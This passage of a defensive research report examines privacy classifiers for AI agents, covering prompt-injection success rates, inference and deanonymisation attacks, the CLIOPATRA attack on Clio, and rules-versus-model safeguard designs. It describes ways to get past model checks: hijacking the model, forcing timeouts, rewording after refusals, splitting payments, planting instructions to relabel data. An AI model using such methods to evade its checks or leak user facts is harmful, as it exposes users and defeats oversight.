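An average can therefore mislead a user whose assistant is in the scenario that failed, because the average also counts scenarios that never failed. About 7.5% of attempts succeeded in the scenario that failed. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is more than half.

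The number of attempts a real attacker gets depends on the system. A stranger can email the user repeatedly, but may never see what the assistant did with each message. Anthropic notes that its test attackers could practise on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target works and risks detection with each attempt. But one attacker can send the same email to many people. An email that works on 0.1% of assistants would compromise about 1,000 if sent once to each of a million.

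### How far newer models have improved

Supporters of language-model classifiers can reply that resistance to injection is improving quickly. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface, single attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a similar test of Opus 5 in July, attacks succeeded in only one of the 14 scenarios within 200 attempts. Neither 200-attempt result includes additional safeguards.

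Attacks through a web browser show the same trend. Anthropic reports that, without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. The successful attempts against Opus 5 came from 11 of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded in those 11 once Anthropic switched on auto mode.

In December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing such results for many developers' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. The rates for Anthropic's models were slightly higher, and the rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

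Open-weight models, which anyone can download, generally did worse. A user who wants to run the classifier on her own computer, so that no outside company sees her mailbox, may therefore have to choose from the models that a stranger's email can most easily mislead.

Even the best models still fail sometimes. In a public contest in November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. These aren't pure injection rates, because Gray Swan's contests also include attempts to obtain forbidden answers. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in an earlier contest devoted to injection, and no model withstood them all. Schneier (2026) says in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt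 Injection* that preventing injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

A model that has become better at resisting planted instructions may also still accept false reasons for sharing data. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those two models, says that resistance to injection improved but that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. A clinic could make such a claim by writing that the user's doctor has approved the release of her records.

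Gray Swan's tracker covers AI models and has no comparable rate for entity recognisers. The recall tests by Zafar and Nowaczyk and by Vats and colleagues don't provide one either, because nobody kept revising the texts until the tools missed them. Jing's 43.6% measures deliberate evasion of written rules, but the rules were for computer commands. An engineer therefore can't treat a recogniser's immunity to instructions as evidence that it is hard to evade. A more useful test would be to give an agent invented private data, tell it to get the data past the recogniser by any means, and count how often it succeeds.

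## What can leak after every listed identifier is removed

A classifier could find every name, number and address in a message and still let private facts through, because the recipient can work them out from what is left. Finding labelled items may therefore not be the right task.

Suppose the booking assistant's user is ten weeks pregnant and hasn't told anyone at work. Her clinic appointment clashes with a team lunch, so the assistant writes to the colleague organising it: "I'll join you late. Could my fish be fully cooked and the cheese pasteurised? No wine for me, and I'd like a seat near the restroom." The message contains no identifier or medical term for a recogniser to mark, but many colleagues would still guess from it that she is pregnant.

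The assistant could also identify someone without naming her. Suppose the user asks it to seek advice about her sister's illness on a public forum. It leaves out the sister's name but mentions that she is 34, teaches music in the city and moved there from Norway. With invented shares for each fact, the number of people who fit falls quickly:

| Fact | Share of people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
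| Lives in the city | – | 500,000 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 250,000 |
| Is 34 | 1 in 70 | 3,571 |
| Teaches music | 1 in 500 | 7 |
| Moved from Norway | 1 in 200 | 0.04 |

The last figure means that probably nobody else fits, assuming the facts are unrelated. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which presents a tool for removing identifiers from clinical notes, acknowledges that combinations of age, date and location can still single out a patient. Some regulators limit this risk. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a threshold of 0.09 from Ontario's privacy commissioner, or about one in 11, which corresponds to a group of about 11 people if each is equally likely to be the subject.

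### Guessing facts that nobody stated

Language models have been good at this kind of guessing for several years. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 comments from 520 Reddit users. The researchers had already worked out some of the users' attributes by hand, such as location, age and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. In one example, it named Melbourne from a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there.

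After a commercial anonymiser removed places, organisations, dates and similar items from the comments, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The anonymiser helped most when the text stated the attribute plainly. Across the attributes tested, accuracy fell by 41.1 percentage points on the easiest cases and by 7.7 on the hardest. These figures are probably higher than they would be for typical users, because the researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal such details.

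An assistant can also add clues that its user never wrote. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the stored memories of ten invented people. Each set of memories included added records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as a pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The models answered routine messages about travel, meals and meetings, and the researchers scored only cases where the task didn't require the sensitive fact. Another model read each reply and offered up to three guesses about the user. The researchers corrected for lucky guesses by subtracting the rate of correct guesses on replies written without the sensitive records.

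| Model, told not to overshare | Fact stated outright | Fact guessed from the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Without the instruction not to overshare, the rates in the last column ranged from 19.4% to 61.3%. These rates reflect a bad case, since a task counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the fact. Allowing only one guess per reply made little difference, lowering GPT-6.1 Sol's rate to 21.0%.

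Huang and colleagues counted a fact as stated outright if the reply contained a word from a fixed list, such as "pregnant" or "prenatal". A deny list works the same way, and one made from these words would have blocked none of GPT-6.1 Sol's replies. Many of the clues were favours the assistant volunteered, such as the pasteurised cheese.

### From ordinary facts to a name

Until recently, identifying someone from ordinary prose took a skilled person hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the work for $1 to $4 per person. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were correct.

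The researchers also ran the agent on partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. The agent appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists who discussed their past research. These matches are less certain because the researchers had to check them by hand.

A larger experiment tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method based on lists of attributes found 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues warn that success rates could be lower for other users, because people who link their accounts may care less about anonymity than most.

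In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether language models could still identify people after a recogniser had processed the text. They based 822 invented interviews on public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit, and removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model setups each identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the people. Three open-weight models each identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using what they had learned in training.

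The researchers then compared ways of protecting 143 of the interviews, all of which at least one model had already solved:

| Protection | Average identified, 12 setups | Identified by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Presidio | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Removing passages a trained model marks as revealing | 35.1% | 54.5% |
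| Replacing revealing details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the revealing parts were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned with a project and a time period. False details worked better but made the interviews less accurate, and several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. The percentages don't show how easily a model could identify an average person, because everyone in the test had a public profile and the 143 interviews were ones that models could solve.

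### Summaries that passed a privacy check

Clio, a system now renamed Anthropic Insights, lets Anthropic study how people use its models. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. A program groups similar summaries, another model describes each group, and an auditing model rates the privacy of each description from 1 to 5.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of this system in March 2026. They mixed 100 invented medical conversations into 1,000 real ones. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the collection to try to learn the target's disease. Guessing from the three known facts alone succeeded 22% of the time.

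With Qwen models running the system, the attack gave a confident answer for 65% of the targets, and 98.4% of those answers were right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic designed the prompts, it gave a confident answer for 17% of the targets, and all of those answers were right. Larger collections of conversations gave more protection. With 100,000 conversations, the attack on the Claude version extracted the disease for only 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

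The researchers tested the auditing model separately on 163 group descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease. It rated none of them unacceptable and gave the top mark to more than half. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender were common information, and that the symptoms were generic. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for every version didn't help.

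The auditor seems to have assessed each detail separately, without accounting for what someone who already knew the patient's age and symptoms could learn. A release classifier with similar instructions would probably approve the message about the team lunch. The result is therefore evidence against relying on a model's privacy rating, though better instructions might improve it.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that outside testers could not identify any users through the real system. Annamalai and colleagues reply that those tests didn't include an attacker who adds conversations. They acknowledge that such an attacker might need to add many conversations, potentially millions.

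### What an agent's web requests reveal

An agent can leak a private fact without writing to anyone. If the booking assistant reads a health site that offers links about rashes in children, in pregnancy and in old age, the site's owner learns something about the user from which link the assistant opens.

In November 2026, Liang, Deng and colleagues measured this kind of leak in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. They ran four agents with three language models on 500 questions and on 378 turns of conversation involving 26 invented people. The attacker controlled one website, and the researchers added a link to it on about 2,600 pages that the agents were likely to read. The attacker could see only which pages on that site each agent requested.

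The researchers scored the attacker's reconstructions with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.89 for the subjects of the 500 questions and 0.80 for facts about the people. The question score counts only the 94% of cases in which the agent followed the link and left a usable trail. Attempts to make the agents send private data outright succeeded less than 1% of the time. An agent can therefore resist planted instructions well and still reveal private facts through the pages it chooses to visit.

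Four defences lowered the F1 scores by at most 0.03. One was FIDES, whose guarantee doesn't cover this kind of inference. Another checks whether each action serves the user's task, and opening a relevant page does.

### Messages that are harmless one at a time

Several weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose a colleague would initially put the chance that the user is pregnant at 4%, or odds of 1 to 24. Each clue multiplies the odds by how much more common it is among pregnant women than among other women:

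new odds = old odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

With invented values for r, three messages over two months might have this effect:

| Message | r | Chance from this message alone | Chance after all messages so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wine at the team lunch | 3 | 11% | 11% |
| Same morning off every four weeks | 4 | 14% | 33% |
| Can't join the ski weekend | 5 | 17% | 71% |

A classifier that judged each message alone and blocked any that raised the chance that she is pregnant above 50% would let all three through. The calculation assumes that the clues are independent of one another given whether she is pregnant.

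Lermen and colleagues measured a similar effect when they matched Reddit users' comments about films in one forum to the same users' comments in other forums. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The pieces may also come from different agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes cases in which several agents each hold part of a private fact and give answers that are harmless separately but reveal the fact when combined. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, controls that check one step at a time are least effective against this kind of leak.

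### What a language-model classifier would need to know

A language model could catch some of these leaks in principle, but it would need more than the draft message:

| Leak | What the classifier needs | Evidence that it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Clues in one message | What this recipient already knows | A model guessed the facts from the replies, but nobody used it as a filter in that test |
| Identification by combined facts | What the public can look up | Removing passages that a trained model marked cut average identification from 75.1% to 35.1% |
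| Build-up over messages | Everything the recipient has received | Some, from tests with several agents |
| Choice of web pages | The pattern of requests and who runs the sites | None from the four defences tested |

The model that inferred sensitive facts from clues in one message could also help prevent such leaks by checking drafts before the assistant sends them. An engineer could prompt it with "What would this colleague conclude about the writer?" instead of "Does this contain personal data?" But the model in the experiment had only general knowledge. A colleague who has noticed the user feeling sick in the mornings needs fewer clues, and the assistant may have no information about what that colleague has seen.

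A program can help assess identification risk by counting how many documents or people match the details left in a text. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) uses a program to find phrases that few documents in a collection share, then has a language model rewrite them. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes that a language model extract clues from a document and rank possible subjects from a database. If the shortlist is too small, the document stays private or needs more redaction. A personal assistant usually lacks the document collection or database that these methods need.

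To catch leaks that build up across messages, the classifier needs a record of earlier ones. Wu, Delattre and Cao's judge has this record, but the gain they measured came from looking ahead to later recipients. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony* (Langiu, 2026) proposes a small local model that checks a whole conversation for build-up. Its tests used generated prompts with planted secrets, so they are weak evidence about real correspondence.

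*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* offers more direct evidence. Its agents leaked less when they reasoned about what the person asking was trying to learn, but they also did worse on harmless questions. Agents that consulted each other before answering better balanced preventing leaks with answering harmless questions. Asking models to reason step by step was less effective, blocking only 31% to 39% of such reconstructions, according to *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026).

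A record of messages also creates a risk, because anyone who obtains it can analyse all the messages together. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) measures this risk as the share of 24 user attributes that a language model can correctly infer from everything an agent has stored.

### Remedies that don't depend on recognising the leak

The most direct remedy is to withhold the sensitive fact from the agent, because an assistant that doesn't know about the pregnancy can't hint at it. Huang and colleagues suggest removing memories that a task doesn't need, though they didn't test this. As with AirGapAgent, the agent would probably also lack some details it needs. In the lunch example, the user would have to remember to ask for pasteurised cheese herself.

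When a fact is useful to someone, limiting who receives it preserves more of its usefulness than withholding it from everyone. The assistant could send the meal requirements to the restaurant, which doesn't know the user, and tell her colleague only that she will be late. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested a similar idea in 485 scenarios where agents pass data to one another. Their program removes a protected value only if the next recipient isn't allowed to have it.

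| Protection | Improper disclosures remaining | Proper disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | – |
| Remove every protected value found | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Remove according to recipient | 29.25% | 94.1% |

This program can remove only the values it finds, and 95.5% of the remaining disclosures were values it missed. Limiting recipients without a detector, for instance by allowing the agent to write only to the restaurant, avoids that problem but blocks a larger number of useful messages. Neither version controls what a permitted recipient infers.

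For web requests, Liang and colleagues propose that the agent download everything a page links to and make its choices using the local copies. This lowered the attacker's F1 from 0.89 to 0.39 for questions and from 0.80 to 0.39 for personal facts. The attacker still recovered nearly all the true facts, but they were mixed with many false ones. Agents fetched more than four times as many pages and took about 1.3 times as long.

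Aggregation with a formal guarantee works differently. Under differential privacy, a program adds randomness so that its output depends only slightly on any one record. For any two collections D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs S, the program M must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If δ is negligible, ε = 1 means that one person's record can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely.

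Annamalai and colleagues also ran their attack on URANIA, a system similar to Clio that offers this guarantee. At ε = 25, 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio in the same test. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Both settings guarantee very little, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion. The protection at ε = 25 came from random diseases that URANIA sometimes added to its descriptions. Even at these settings, URANIA's descriptions were substantially less useful and covered fewer topics, and a smaller ε would require more randomness.

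Differential privacy also can't protect the booking itself, because it suits statistics about many people and the clinic needs one patient's exact date of birth and allergies.

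## Whether combining the two kinds lowers the risk

The clinic needs some real private details, so the assistant needs a reliable check on what it sends. An engineer can check each detail with both a rule-based classifier (a recogniser plus a table of who may receive what) and a language model. Whether this is safer than using only one depends largely on what happens when they disagree.

### Three ways to join them

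The engineer could send a detail only if both classifiers allow it, or send it if either allows it. The rules could also decide the cases they cover and leave the rest to the model. The choice matters most when an attacker has taken control of the model and makes it allow everything:

| Arrangement | A private detail leaks if | With the model hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Both must allow | Both miss it | The rules still block whatever they would block alone |
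| Either may allow | At least one misses it | Everything goes out |
| Rules first, model for the rest | The rules wrongly allow it, or they don't cover it and the model misses it | Everything the rules don't cover goes out |

If the rules and the model must both allow data to be shared, the pair never lets through anything that the rules alone would have stopped, however badly the model behaves. A hijacked model could still block the whole booking, but that wouldn't leak any data. The protection is lost if the engineer loosens the rules because a model now backs them up.

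If approval from either the classifier or the language model is enough to share data, the model can override the classifier's block. An attacker then has to persuade only the model.

Claude Code's user rules work in the safer way. According to Anthropic, rules that forbid an action or require asking the user apply before the model classifier sees the action, so the classifier can't override them. A program the user adds to check actions can't override them either, even if it returns "allow". Within the classifier, however, the slow check can lift the fast check's blocks, which is why adding the slow check raised the miss rate.

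Rules that allow an action need more care, because the model doesn't check the actions they allow. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had a rule that was nearly as broad. Auto mode now ignores such rules.

Requiring both classifiers to allow a detail produces more false positives, because either one can block it by mistake. Suppose the rules wrongly block 10% of necessary details and the model wrongly blocks 5%. If these mistakes are independent, together they wrongly block 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. A booking that needs four details would then have at least one wrongly blocked 47% of the time, compared with 34% for the rules alone.

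Precision figures on messy text suggest a similar drawback to combining Presidio with the small language model Qwen. For every 100 private items, Qwen wrongly marked about 7 harmless pieces of text and Presidio about 27. An assistant that masked everything either one marked would therefore remove between 27 and 34 harmless pieces, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

Combined safeguards can also produce more false positives than separate tests predict. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) stacked seven safeguards around a chatbot. The safeguards' individual results implied that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

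### How many private items get past both

On messy text, Presidio missed 22% of private items and Qwen missed 21.3%. If their misses were independent, the share that got past both would be:

0.22 × 0.213 ≈ 0.047

The chance that a message with four private items leaks at least one would then be:

1 − (1 − 0.22 × 0.213)⁴ ≈ 0.17

That is a large improvement on the roughly 63% for either tool alone. But two tools often find the same items hard. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact joint miss rate for two classifiers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

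joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, and with these two miss rates it can't exceed about 0.98. Applying the formula to Presidio and Qwen gives:

| Correlation ρ | Items that get past both | Four-item messages that leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 6.4% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 9.8% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 14.9% | 47% |
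| 0.98 | 21.3% | 62% |

Locations, where both tools struggled with invented city names, show why the true figure is probably worse than 4.7%. The overall average hides how much the benefit of combining the tools depends on the type of data:

| Type of data | Presidio misses | Qwen misses | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 23.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Names | 4.9% | 22.3% | 1.1% |
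| Card numbers | 30.0% | 45.7% | 13.7% |
| Locations | 54.3% | 52.9% | 28.7% |

If both tools fail on the same city names, together they could miss as many as 53% of locations. Masking would reduce the damage somewhat, because it would also hide the cities that Qwen mislabelled. Zafar and Nowaczyk propose running the tools in parallel and merging their results, but they didn't test the combination, so the joint miss rate is unknown.

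Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two classifiers miss the same case, though for computer commands. The test used the rules from AgentTrust, four language models and 560 commands that a classifier should block. The rules missed 13.4% of these and one Claude model missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two Claude models that each missed 10.5% did much worse as a pair. 5.2% of the commands got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Choosing models from different companies helped little.

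This supports pairing a model with rules rather than with another model. The benefit was smaller on a harder set of 558 risky commands from another team, where the rules missed 77% and the models missed 60% to 73%. On that set, the overlap between the commands missed by the rules and those missed by a model was about midway between what independent errors would produce and complete overlap.

Yang's rules were all written patterns. A neural entity recogniser learns from text, as a language model does, so their misses may overlap more.

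Improving one classifier doesn't necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three models had missed. An engineer therefore needs to test the combination on the same messages, because separate scores don't show what each part adds.

### When the model alone would be better

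An engineer may find the false positives of a pair unacceptable and have to choose one classifier. The choice then depends on how much of the incoming text is hostile. Let a be the hostile share, m the miss rate in ordinary text and s the miss rate under attack, with R for the rules and L for the language model. Their average miss rates are:

rules: (1 − a)m_R + a s_R

model: (1 − a)m_L + a s_L

The model has the lower average when:

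(1 − a)(m_R − m_L) > a(s_L − s_R)

The left side is what the model saves in ordinary text, and the right side is what it loses to attackers. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the rules miss 30% of private items in ordinary text and 40% under attack, while the model misses 10% and 80%. The last column assumes independent misses:

| Hostile share | Rules alone | Model alone | Both must allow |
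|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.1% | 10.7% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 31.0% | 17.0% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 35.0% | 45.0% | 17.5% |

The model is better than the rules until a third of the text is hostile, but that result depends on the model's large advantage in ordinary text. With the measured miss rates of 22% and 21.3%, and the same invented gap under attack, the rules become better once about 1.7% of the text is hostile.

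The condition also treats every leak as equally harmful. A psychiatric history sent to an attacker who was looking for it may do much more damage than one sent to a clinic by mistake. If each leak to an attacker counts ten times as much as an accidental one, the break-even point in the illustration falls from 33% to just under 5%.

These averages can badly understate the risk to a user targeted by an attacker. With 1% hostile text, the model's average miss rate is 10.7%, but under attack it is 80%. A determined attacker can also change these figures by sending more messages and revising them until the model fails. The pair's figures are no more reliable as a forecast, because an attacker can look for wording that defeats both classifiers. The engineer would also have to guess the recogniser's miss rate under attack, which nobody has measured well.

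### Letting the rules decide first

Using rules first and a model for the rest saves a lot of computing. In June 2026, Meta described such a system, which labels the company's own data fields so that other programs can apply the right privacy controls. A field called "age", for example, may hold a person's age or a setting for how long to keep a temporary file. Rules settle about 85% of requests in milliseconds. The model handles the rest, taking seconds and about 400 times as much computing for each. Sending every request to the model would take about six and a half times as much computing as the combined system.

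Meta also uses the model to produce new rules. When a pattern in the labels looks stable, the system proposes a rule and tests it against labels that people have reviewed. It then runs the rule on live requests without letting it affect the result. A person must approve any rule that could change how Meta protects sensitive data. In one case, a broad new rule settled more requests but missed more fields of a sensitive type, so Meta narrowed the rule before using it.

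The handover from rules to model can fail without anyone noticing. A bug in Meta's system sent the model requests that the rules should have decided. The only visible sign was that the rules' share of decisions stopped growing, even as Meta added more rules.

Meta's classifier labels company data fields, not text from attackers, so its 85% figure is weak evidence of how safe the arrangement would be for email. An attacker writing to the booking assistant can ask for something no rule covers, which sends the decision to the model, so the model could end up handling all the attacks. An engineer could limit the damage by letting the model release only less sensitive details on its own and requiring the user's approval for anything else the rules don't cover.

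*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) uses a similar sequence to find personal data before a user's question reaches a chatbot. Patterns run first, and an entity recogniser reads what is left. A small neural tagger then rechecks the recogniser's uncertain matches and looks for anything missed. On 1,060 questions, the patterns alone scored an F1 of 65.1%. The recogniser added 31.5 percentage points and the tagger less than one, for a total of 97.4%. Jathanna chose the thresholds using the test data, so the scores are probably too high. The tagger can lift a block by rejecting an uncertain match, but this is less dangerous than letting a language model lift blocks, because the tagger can't follow instructions.

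### When an agent drafts the labels

An engineer might also have an agent draft the labels that the rules rely on. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, examine the risk of doing this in systems where companies exchange trade documents under written policies. In their example, a policy hides identities, such as the name of the company receiving the goods. If an agent relabels that field as public, the system discloses the name even though the policy hasn't changed. An attacker could cause this by planting an instruction in the data the agent reads when it drafts the labels.

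Lee and Lee tested six such changes in a simulation. Each one let through 64 or 80 requests that the policy had blocked before. A program that compared the old and new policy text flagged none of the changes, because the text had not changed. The booking assistant would have the same weakness if an agent could relabel the user's psychiatric history as general health information.

To address this, Lee and Lee would let the agent draft labels but not publish them. Two people must review any change to a label, and their approval covers only the exact draft they read. A central team would need one reviewer for every 20 to 138 companies, depending mainly on how many drafts each company submits. The design would send all six changes to reviewers, but Lee and Lee didn't measure whether the reviewers would notice the problem, and a harmful change can look like an ordinary correction. They also haven't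 yet built the central register of labels that the design needs.

Correct labels don't protect data outside the labelled fields. In a separate test, Lee and Lee had a program remove protected fields before a document reached a language model. This worked in all 105 ordinary cases but failed in all seven measurable cases where the value appeared elsewhere or in another form, such as in free text. A second classifier would have to catch those values.

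### When a classifier gives no answer

A language model may time out or return an answer the program can't read, as Qwen did for 2.5% of messy messages. If the program treats this failure as permission to send, only the rules check the message. Qwen's 21.3% miss rate already counts the private items in messages with unreadable answers as missed. Holding those messages would lower the rate to roughly 19%.

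Holding the message matters more when someone is attacking, because the attacker may be able to cause the failure. For example, a very long email might make the model time out. If the assistant sent its reply after every timeout, the attacker could easily bypass the model.

A timeout still differs from a refusal. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, reports the two separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. After a timeout, the booking assistant could reasonably retry the check and, if the retry also fails, ask the user.

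The number of refusals needs a limit too, because an agent that keeps rewording a request may eventually get it past the model. Codex interrupts the agent after repeated refusals. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewing model checks the retry too, taking the user's approval into account. Under the same rule, permission for the booking assistant to send the employer's name to one clinic would not extend to the next.

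### When to ask the user

Asking the user is safe only if she answers correctly, but many designs count every such question as a safe outcome. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 asked for human review of 47 of the 560 dangerous commands. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every review stopped the command and 9.8% if none did. If reviewers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the rate would be about 8.7%.

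That experiment also shows that a tired reviewer adds little to a classifier. The classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943. If the testers' refusals had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

Part of the problem is the number of approval requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often leave users to choose between frequent requests and a reviewing model that they can barely control. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that sending every case to a person can be less safe than sending only some. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers approve more carelessly as their workload grows. That assumption is consistent with Anthropic's experiment, in which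 refusals declined over a session.

A classifier can sharply cut the number of questions an agent asks the user. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, the reviewing model refused seven. The agent found a safer route for four of those and asked the user about the other three.

The wording of the approval request matters as well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user approval played a part in 105. In 80 of them, approval was automatic. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. Wang and colleagues note that some products ask whether to allow an action without giving any context, so the user has to guess.

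People seem to review a whole plan more carefully than a single step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may dislike more of the plans for other reasons, so the difference doesn't prove that they spot danger better when they review a plan. Still, the booking assistant should probably show the user one list of what it proposes to send instead of asking about each detail separately. If the two classifiers disagree about her employer's name, the assistant could mark that item and say that the clinic asked for it but the booking doesn't seem to need it.

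Asking fewer questions helps only if the assistant still asks about the right things. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated payment agents whose users became more likely to approve with each request. When an agent asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions the agent could take without asking. In one scenario, the attacker split a payment into pieces too small to trigger a question. This worked every time until the researchers set a limit on the total. The booking assistant could similarly reveal the user's pregnancy through several messages, none sensitive enough on its own for the assistant to ask her first.
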